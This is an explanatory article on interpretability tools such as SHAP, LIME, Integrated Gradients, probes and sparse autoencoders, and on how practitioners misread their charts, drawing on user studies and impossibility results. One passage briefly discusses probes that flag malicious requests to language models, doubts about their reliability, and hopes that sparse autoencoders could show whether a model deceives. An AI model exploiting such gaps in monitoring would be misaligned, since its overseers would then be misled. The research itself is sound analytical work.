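# How interpretability tools are misused outside specialist research groups

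## What do attribution and probing tools report, and who uses them outside research groups?

Interpretability research aims to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. People can't see this by looking at the model directly, because a model that scores loan applications may combine hundreds of decision trees, and a large language model contains billions of numerical weights. Researchers have written tools that summarise a model's behaviour in a form people can understand, usually a ranked list or a coloured picture. Attribution tools score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Probing tools examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an output and report what information they contain. Both kinds of tool began in research groups, but doctors, bank staff, auditors and people who test AI systems for safety now read their results too.

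### Attribution

Suppose a hypothetical model predicts the chance that a loan applicant will default. Its average prediction across all applicants is 10%, but it predicts 40% for one applicant. An attribution divides the extra 30 percentage points among the applicant's features, which are inputs such as income or past missed payments.

The best-known rule for doing this comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to share a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses of the rule together under the name SHAP, which is now both a family of methods and a widely used software package. The score of feature $i$ is

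$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is then the change in output when $i$ joins the group, and the fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the output moves when $i$ is revealed, and average that movement over every possible order.

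Suppose the loan model has only two features, income and missed payments. The output is 10% with neither known, 16% with only income known, 22% with only missed payments known, and 40% with both known. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 12. Missed payments add 12 or 24, so their score is 18. The scores add up to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%.

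The two middle percentages depend on a choice, because most models cannot process an application with the income box empty. Someone has to decide what "only missed payments are known" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three usual answers. The software can fill in one fixed reference value. It can fill in incomes from other applicants, called the background data, and average the outputs. Or it can use only incomes that tend to go with this applicant's record of missed payments, which keeps the combinations realistic but requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another. The second and third methods give the same scores only if the features are independent, which is unlikely for income and missed payments.

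Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley rule is the only additive one that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is sound and explains much of SHAP's appeal, but it starts from a value function that someone has already chosen. The formula yields no scores until someone defines what "known" and "absent" mean, and changing the background data changes the scores.

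LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes thousands of altered copies of an input and records the model's output on each. For a text, it makes the copies by deleting words at random. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original, and presents the few largest weights as the explanation. This can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup messages with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. They also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that represents it faithfully. They suggested estimating how good the fit is and showing the user that estimate.

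The usual attribution for images is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The map shows the size of each gradient but not its sign, so a bright patch marks pixels where a small change would move the score a lot, but not whether the score would rise or fall. Grad-CAM, a later method common in medical imaging, also uses gradients and produces a coarser map of regions.

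A gradient has an awkward blind spot. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is zero, even if the feature did all the work of getting the score up there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature $i$ the score

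$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model, and the scores sum to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at $x'$. SHAP scores obey a similar sum, yet the two methods can disagree completely. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients credits the first number with everything, while the Shapley rule splits the credit in half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. A reader with only one of the charts would never suspect there was a choice.

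### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Attribution tools assign scores to the input, while probing tools examine the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while processing an input. In a language model, every layer produces a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that sorts texts by sentiment and a probe trained to predict parts of speech from one of its layers. The researcher trains the probe on some labelled examples and tests it on others. A high test score suggests that the information is present in the activations, although a flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising.

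A probe may detect information in a model that the model does not use, because the probe is trained separately and the model's own task plays no part in that training. Similarly, a loan file may contain the applicant's date of birth, but finding it there does not show that the loan officer looked at it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to detect the property.

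A researcher has to change something inside a model and watch the output to find out what the model uses. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains one way to do this, called activation patching, for newcomers. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", copies one activation, and pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change in that sentence. Some doubt remains even then, because an edit can change the answer through a route inside the model that was dormant until the researcher intervened. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case.

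Unlike a probe, which can find only what its maker chose to look for, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to make that choice in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Here "feature" means a learned direction in the activations, whereas in attribution it means an input. The learned features have no names, so people or another language model look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "deception".

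That label is a guess about what the feature responds to. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, rate a label as weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples. Testing the label on new texts, including similar texts that should not activate the feature, gives better evidence. The researchers also warn that an inactive feature does not show that a concept is absent, since the concept may be spread over several features or absorbed by a more specialised one. As with probes, a feature may predict something well without the model relying on it.

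### Misuse, disuse and manipulation

The terms for what goes wrong are older than any of these tools. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) studied how operators use automated systems, and defined misuse as relying on them too much and disuse as neglecting them. They found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse.

Misuse of an interpretability tool means relying on it, with no intent to deceive, for a conclusion its output does not support. A well-meaning bank employee misuses an attribution if they see a high score for missed payments and promise the applicant that a year of prompt payment will bring approval. Disuse means ignoring a tool that would have helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. A team that never looked at an attribution could easily deploy a model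 that had learned to read ID numbers. Warnings about misuse can lead to disuse, because an analyst they scare away from attribution altogether will miss the ID number too.

Manipulation is deliberate deception. A lender could search for settings that give a sensitive feature a low score, and Sarpong and Commey cite research in which attackers obtained almost any attribution map they wanted while barely changing the prediction. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) makes much the same distinction between "unintentional misuse" and "intentional abuse". Readers often can't tell from the chart alone which has happened, because an analyst who accepted a setting without thinking can produce the same chart as one who picked it to hide something.

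### From the method paper to the chart

The inventors of these methods wanted outsiders to use them. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache count towards a model's prediction of flu, while the lack of fatigue counts against it. The doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the model. Sundararajan and colleagues promoted Integrated Gradients as easy even for novices. In a company or a hospital, though, an explanation usually passes through several people before it reaches the manager or the doctor.

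A SHAP score for a refused loan depends on a value function, $v(S)$, which Lundberg and Lee's original paper defines as the model's expected output given the known features. They also describe two optional assumptions that make it quicker to compute, namely that the features are independent and that the model is linear. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that TreeSHAP, a fast version for models made of decision trees, uses a different value function and can assign a nonzero score to a feature that has no influence on the model. Someone who has read the original paper and runs TreeSHAP may therefore misunderstand what the score measures. The software's definition of an absent feature is in its code, and an analyst can produce a chart without seeing it.

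Analysts know things about a tool's reliability that the chart does not show. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. One, a principal data scientist in finance, found LIME "highly volatile", with very different results from run to run depending on the random seed and the features. The same person found SHAP's results consistent but would not say that this was good enough. A finished chart normally comes from a single run, so it does not show the variation between runs. Experience may affect how much of this variation an analyst notices. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert and novice data scientists and found that novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use.

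The same finance interviewee described giving plots to the audit, legal, compliance and fair lending teams so that they could "carry that up the chain". Once those teams trusted the work, the data scientists had more freedom to choose models and faced less monitoring. Hong and colleagues sort the people in such an exchange into builders, who make the model; breakers, such as auditors and medical experts, who check it; and consumers, who act on its output. Builders described a "curse of knowledge" that made it hard to work out what the others did not know, so they are likely to leave out caveats that seem too obvious to mention. A few interviewees implied that the mere presence of an explanation could comfort people as a sign of "due diligence".

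This is the best direct account of how explanations circulate within companies, but it is one-sided. The researchers recruited the 22 participants through acquaintances and referrals, and seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. None worked in audit or compliance, so we don't know how the auditors interpreted the plots.

In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health research, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP. Most presented the results as a bar plot or a "beeswarm" plot with a dot for each person, usually showing 20 features with the most important at the top. Such plots often summarize explanations of hundreds of predictions rather than explaining one. A clinician, manager or regulator can see which feature ranked first and by how much, but not the background data, what counts as an "absent" feature,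 the other runs, or whether the method passes basic sanity checks, which some popular methods fail.

### Who the users are

The clearest figures come from finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports survey responses from 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, most often a general ranking of feature importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). The most common type of model was gradient boosting, at 32% of uses. These models are usually large collections of decision trees, which TreeSHAP was designed to explain. The people who need the explanations include credit and fraud analysts, compliance staff, and bank representatives who have to tell customers why they were turned down. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they had, while 34% reported a complete one. The firms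 attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers, so the figure does not measure how well people read SHAP charts, but it does suggest that some readers have little else to check the charts against.

In medicine, the users are clinicians and the researchers who build models for them. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, whose company had a model to help plan lung cancer treatment, said physicians almost always wanted an explanation of the prediction. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 36 studies, of which about 21 used SHAP, 12 Grad-CAM and 11 LIME. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, reports that such methods are chosen more for their popularity than through systematic comparison. The review's figures count published studies, and the number of doctors who see such charts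 on an ordinary working day could be much smaller.

Safety evaluation relies more on probes and sparse autoencoders. Its users judge whether a language model is safe to release, or screen the requests people send it afterwards. Developers have proposed using probes to flag malicious requests from a model's activations, a practice that *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines critically. Hopes for sparse autoencoders go further. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features, which would guarantee that it will not deceive anyone. Most of these tools are still designed for people with a research background. Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other methods, mainly attribution, and mostly from outside language models.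 Expectations about how safety evaluators will read probes therefore rest largely on studies of those other methods.

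## How well do practitioners read the output of these tools?

The data scientists who build a model are usually the first to read its attribution charts, and they choose which charts auditors, managers and doctors will see. If they misread one, later readers have little chance of catching the mistake. Researchers have tested how well data scientists read such charts, mostly by giving them a model with known faults and recording what they conclude. These studies used attribution charts, or similar charts, for models of tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one row per person. None covered probes or sparse autoencoders.

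### Six problems in a census dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues ran the best-known test, reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They asked six data scientists at a large technology company what went wrong in their daily work, and built six of those problems into an exercise for eleven participants. Each participant got data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a set of charts and a printed tutorial. Five had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. The other six had a generalised additive model, or GAM, which predicts by adding up a separate curve for each feature. Researchers call this a glass-box model because its charts show the curves it calculates with. Both models were about 90% accurate.

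On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Participants rated how well they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and how reasonable the explanations were at 5.0.

The average overstates the group's skill at reading charts, because two of the problems needed little of it. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults in the data, and the group found these only 11 times out of a possible 44. For example, the dataset recorded education twice, in words and as a number, which can split the credit between two features so that each looks less important than education is. It also listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker"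 and "Federal Govt" as if they were different kinds of employer.

The most instructive fault involved missing ages. Analysts often fill gaps in data with the average value, and the researchers imitated this by changing the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people really are 38 and 300 of them are high earners. If filling gaps adds another 1,000 high earners at that age, the share of high earners at 38 rises from 30% to 65%, while the share at 37 and 39 stays near 30%. A model trained on this data learns that being exactly 38 predicts a high income. A faithful chart of the model therefore shows a sharp spike at 38, which describes the model accurately but is not evidence that people earn more at that age.

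Four of the eleven participants raised the problem. Another saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another participant ran a statistical test on the data, which agreed with SHAP about age. This participant concluded "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test used the same altered data the model had learned from, so it could not reveal that the ages were false.

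Kaur also worked on two of the later studies described below, which makes a replication by someone else valuable even on a small scale. Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. The data came from applications for home-equity credit, and the filled-in average produced a spike at 78 in a feature called average months in file. Five of the problems appeared in both studies:

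| Problem | Kaur and colleagues: found by, of 11 | Baghele: found by, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| The same information in two features | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary bands for a continuous number | 3 | 1 |
| Too few errors to show how to improve the model | 8 | 4 |

Nearly all of the bank's staff noticed the spike, perhaps because people can easily imagine why someone would earn well at 38 but have no obvious explanation for 78 months. The staff did about as well as the first group on the category with several names and worse on the other three problems, most clearly the last. They were also more cautious than the first group's confidence would suggest, rating their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85 out of 7.

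Participants who noticed a fault did not always act on it. One asked "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" and still gave 7 out of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. Baghele classes this as disuse, because the participant did not use the tool to investigate. It looks at least as much like misuse, because the participant was fully confident in a chart with an unexplained jump. Baghele alone analysed the interviews, and all ten participants came from one bank, so the thesis can't establish how common disuse or misuse is. It does show that the low detection rate for the age spike doesn't hold for every group of data scientists.

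### Charts with the wrong labels

To get firmer numbers, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same census data and models. They randomly assigned each person to see either GAM or SHAP charts, which were either genuine or manipulated. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most.

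People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment as people who saw the genuine charts did. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated its readiness above the neutral midpoint.

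The manipulation had corrupted the charts but not the models, so the participants were wrong to doubt the models instead of the charts. Their mistake is partly excusable, because anyone who trusts a chart that shows a model relying on nonsense should think less of the model. Recommending deployment anyway is harder to excuse. Still, a survey rating has no consequences, and with about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small drop in the deployment ratings. Most participants who called the model ready also seemed to rely more on their experience of other projects than on the charts, so changing the charts could have only a limited effect on their opinions.

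The survey also asked people what the charts' axes represented. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately. For charts of overall feature rankings and charts of one feature's effect, 1.9% did. Around half the participants showed no understanding, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the outcomes recorded in the data. Many others just repeated the axis title. People can name the third most important feature on a chart without knowing what the length of its bar measures, but they can't then tell whether the bar is long enough to matter.

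Some of the results favour the glass-box model. Participants with GAM charts answered more of the chart-reading questions correctly than those with SHAP charts, felt surer of their understanding and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. However, the study compared two software packages explaining two different models, so the results don't show whether the glass-box principle or the chart design caused these differences.

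### Working with and without ready-made charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had an interpretability tool, so it could not show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the census data, again with the false ages and the duplicated education feature. Two groups had static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let users change an applicant's details and see the new prediction. The control group had an ordinary notebook with no ready-made explanations.

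| Group | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The researchers report the gap in accuracy as "17%", meaning 17 percentage points. The control group got about three of the five questions right, and the others about two. The lower score is about what random guessing would achieve, an average of 40%, because each question had five options and the researchers counted two of them as correct.

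Some people with tools did more than guess, however. The researchers had written some of the wrong options to look plausible, and the pattern of answers suggests that these misled people. In one question, participants saw the chart for one person with the prediction cut off, and had to work out the prediction. Adding up the bars gave an income above $50,000. One wrong option was based on a large negative bar, which was only the model's starting value before it considered any feature. Another was based on the assumption that the person probably earned less because they had never married. Many of the plausible answers that people with tools chose were wrong, mainly because they picked the option that looked most obvious on the chart.

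Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Readers get a good-enough answer from a finished chart almost at once, so they stop there. The control group had to read documentation and write code before they had anything to look at, and by then they had learned more about the data.

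Some of the difference has more ordinary causes. Writing code takes time, so the control group's extra 15 minutes don't prove that it thought harder. That group could also produce its own explanations, and its hints included some of the necessary code and, for the question about the hidden prediction, the chart itself. The experiment therefore compares charts that people receive with charts that they have to work for. Hints alone probably don't explain the gap in accuracy, since the groups with interactive tools used at least as many hints and scored no better than the groups with static charts.

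The experiment also weakens the case for glass-box models. GAM charts had been easier to read in the 2020 survey, but in this experiment 44% of answers were correct with GAM charts and 42% with SHAP, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey questions were mostly about what a chart displayed, while the experiment's questions were about what the model would do and why. Being able to read a chart may not be enough to answer them.

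### Why practitioners trust the charts

One reason is that people can find a plausible story for almost any ranking of familiar features. A participant in the 2020 survey, shown a rearranged SHAP chart for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job, decided that a high predicted income "makes actual sense". Another, shown genuine charts, approved of the model favouring widowed people, reasoning that they were likely to inherit. Both were supposed to check whether the model was sound, but they used the charts to argue that it was.

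Several of the eleven participants in the notebook exercise also trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the researchers were showing them "for a reason". None of the ten data scientists at ING gave popularity as a reason, so this may vary between workplaces. The participants in the notebook exercise may also have trusted the charts because researchers provided them, which would make reputation seem more important than it was.

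Practitioners misread the charts partly because the charts show numbers without explanation. SHAP scores for a model that predicts yes or no are often in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. On this scale, a score of +1 moves a prediction from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A reader who mistakes the score for a change in probability will badly misjudge at least one of these changes. The tutorials described the scores, but most participants still found them confusing and carried on anyway. Many also didn't notice that the charts' axes covered different ranges, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed.

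One participant who did notice was exasperated by SHAP's force plot, which draws the features as arrows pushing a prediction up or down along a single line, and asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Later evidence supports the complaint. In two experiments with a total of 546 participants, Collaris, Liang and Willemsen found that people seemed to do worse with force plots than with bar charts or waterfall plots, which stack the contributions step by step. This held regardless of the participants' skills and experience.

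Even practitioners who know a chart's weaknesses may keep using it because it is quick. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who had used interpretability tools. All ten relied somewhere in their work on the standard ranking, which averages the size of each feature's scores over the whole dataset. Some pointed out that the average hides features that are rare but decisive, and one called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary". Seven developers were shown several rankings of the same features side by side, and they became less certain that they understood the model. That was probably an improvement, but they worried about how long comparing rankings would take in their own work.

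Finally, practitioners tend to lean towards deployment. In the 2020 survey, participants wrote that they would try the model in practice and see if it worked, and some said they would simply ask a customer to trust their judgement. Participants also credited the tools with abilities that no such tool had, such as checking automatically for unfair outcomes. Those who gave low deployment ratings had mostly used the charts to look for problems, and one of them wrote, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

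Apart from the comparison of chart types, these explanations rest on what participants said about themselves. No study here varied only a tool's popularity or only the labels on its scales, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

### Confidence and experience

Practitioners' confidence is an unreliable guide to whether they are right. In the 2020 survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 experiment, the more accurate participants were less confident in their answers (correlation −0.25) and more inclined to suspect errors in the data. This may again be because the studies asked different questions, since someone who is rightly confident about reading a bar can still be overconfident about the model behind it. The second result is also harder to interpret because the control group was both more accurate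 and more cautious. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a related gap among fraud analysts, who use models without building them. Explanations made the analysts more confident but no better at their task.

Ease of use is also an unreliable measure of how well people understand a tool's output. In the 2024 experiment, people who found their set-up easier to use put in less effort and asked for fewer hints, which the researchers treat as signs of satisficing. Yet developers often test for ease of use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested SHAP and two other kinds of explanation with ten novices and ten experts, and its stated goals were to assess the interface's usability and the users' satisfaction. A tool could score well on both and still leave its users wrong about the model.

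Among the 197 people in the 2020 survey, those who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. The correlation between experience and confidence was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. One participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in a rearranged chart, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not stop people from satisficing, though those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were somewhat less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart.

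The newest comparison, by Naqvi and colleagues, separates scepticism from accuracy more clearly. They gave 12 experts and 11 novices SHAP charts for a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices answered 81% of ten questions correctly and the experts 74%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Scores varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be chance, but the experts showed no sign of an advantage. The researchers had discarded a first round of participants after finding that most knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. Anyone repeating the 2020 survey online today will face the same problem.

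Novices spent longer on the tutorial, treated SHAP as the truth about the model and went back to the charts before answering. Experts studied one example of a chart, skimmed the similar ones and often wrote their own code to test an idea. The questions rewarded close reading of the charts, which suited the novices, but did not test how they would cope with a misleading chart. The experts' caution should help with misleading charts, but they often doubted the wrong thing. Several saw odd patterns that came from the data or the model and took them as evidence against SHAP. People in the survey made the opposite mistake and doubted the model because of a false chart. Only two of the twelve correctly distinguished SHAP's faults from those of the data and the model.

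## What does a high attribution score allow someone to conclude?

Even when the software works perfectly, a high attribution score alone does not show that a feature causes the outcome, that changing the feature would change the prediction by the amount shown, or that the feature carries information about the outcome. Similarly, a score close to zero does not by itself show that the model ignores the feature. Readers tend to draw these conclusions anyway. They need to know what a correctly computed score means before they can tell a tool's faults from a model's.

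### "This feature causes the outcome"

In the example that Ribeiro and colleagues used to introduce LIME, a patient's sneezing counted towards a prediction of flu. If the patient takes a drug that stops the sneezing, the model will predict a lower chance of flu, but the patient will still have flu, because sneezing is a symptom of flu and not its cause.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a true feature, which belongs to the patient, from the input, which is the number someone enters into the model. The inputs cause the output, because the model computes the output from them, but that gives no information about how the patient's true features relate to the disease.

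A model can predict equally well from many kinds of relationship. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a genetic mutation that makes a disease more likely and a disease that changes the anatomy visible in a scan. A hidden common cause can also link a feature to a disease when neither affects the other. All of these produce a statistical association, which is all the model needs. An attribution computed from the model can't show which kind of relationship produced the association.

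The causal reading is therefore a logical error, and computing the scores more precisely does not fix it. SHAP's own documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg. The article warns that it is "tempting" to assume that the tools also identify what decision makers should change to get a different outcome. The wording of some clinical papers invites this assumption.

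### "Changing this feature would change the prediction by this much"

This claim is only about the model, so it looks safer. But suppose three lenders each have a model with a single input, the number of years an applicant has held their current job. The reference case is someone with zero years. Since there is only one input, it gets all the credit, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients score it as the applicant's output minus the reference output. These are the invented results for an applicant with five years in the job:

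| Model | Approval chance at 0 years | At 4 years | At 5 years | At 6 years | Score (points) | Effect of one more year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 70% | 80% | +50 | +10 |
| B | 20% | 75% | 70% | 65% | +50 | −5 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0 | +10 |

Models A and B give the same score, but waiting another year helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C behave identically between four and six years, yet one gives a score of 50 and the other zero. The score compares the applicant with a distant reference case, so it doesn't show the effect of waiting another year, which is what the applicant wants to know.

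*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem is general. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is linear if, when the model adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

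The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature varies over a continuous range, and some of the background data lie outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that small range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

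Suppose a user wants to know from the score whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Call the chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity, and the chance of recognising a rising one the specificity, each measured on the model where the user does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who can guarantee recognising falling models 90% of the time can guarantee recognising rising ones at most 10% of the time. Someone who ignored the score and guessed "falling" nine times out of ten would do just as well. SHAP is unreliable for this question because it meets the theorem's conditions. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem differently, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

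To test whether attribution scores are more reliable for the models people actually train than for all possible models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and compared the change in output with what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The researchers also proved that for one family of very simple curves, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

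Querying the model directly is more reliable than relying on an attribution score. The applicant's bank can enter six years instead of five and read off the new prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many such queries a user needs, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. By that formula, five random queries are enough for a 92% chance of noticing that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together, and a similar guarantee for ten features takes about 20,000.

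Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether a SHAP chart for one applicant reveals anything about the model's predictions for other people. They consider every decision tree that would give this applicant this prediction, then exclude those that would produce a different chart. They call the chart uninformative if, for any finite random sample of other people, the remaining trees can still produce every set of predictions that the full list could.

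They proved that SHAP charts are uninformative in this sense if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. An applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who exactly match the applicant in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a separate box, small enough that nobody inside it matches the applicant in any feature. It can then give those people any predictions without changing the applicant's chart. Collecting more charts doesn't solve this, however large the finite number. Even a generalised additive model has the same problem if its curves can be arbitrarily complicated.

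Charts become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, but this guarantee is weak because the proof uses a sample of more than $2^K$ people for trees of depth $K$, which is over a million for a depth of 20. The boosted models common in finance add up many shallow trees, and 100 trees of depth 6 can amount to a single tree up to 600 levels deep. The proof therefore gives users of such models little reassurance, though a sharper one might work with a smaller sample.

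The negative result is also limited because it covers very contrived trees as well as plausible ones. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities for future work, and they accept that charts are useful for exploring data and debugging. For high-stakes decisions, they want each chart to come with information about how simple or stable the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes "explanation cards" to provide this information.

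### "This feature carries information about the outcome"

A feature can have a high attribution score even if it is unrelated to the real outcome. Such features, called suppressors, help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Dillon and colleagues warn against causal readings, but they also write that tools like SHAP identify the most informative relationships between the inputs and the predicted outcome. Readers could easily take this to mean that a high-scoring feature must tell them something about the real outcome.

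Suppose a disease raises the reading on a blood test by one point, but on half of all days the machine also reads one point too high. Staff measure this drift every morning with a blank sample. Four kinds of patient are then equally common:

| Disease | Drift | Reading | Model output (reading minus drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |

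The model is always right. Drift alone is useless for diagnosis, because half the patients have the disease whether the drift is 0 or 1. For the patient in the third row, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the reading and the drift. If SHAP fills in absent features from other patients, the reading gets a score of 0, because its value of 1 is average, and the drift gets 0.5. If SHAP uses only combinations of values that occur together, each feature gets 0.25. A doctor who sees a chart of either set of scores could easily conclude that drift is a sign of the disease.

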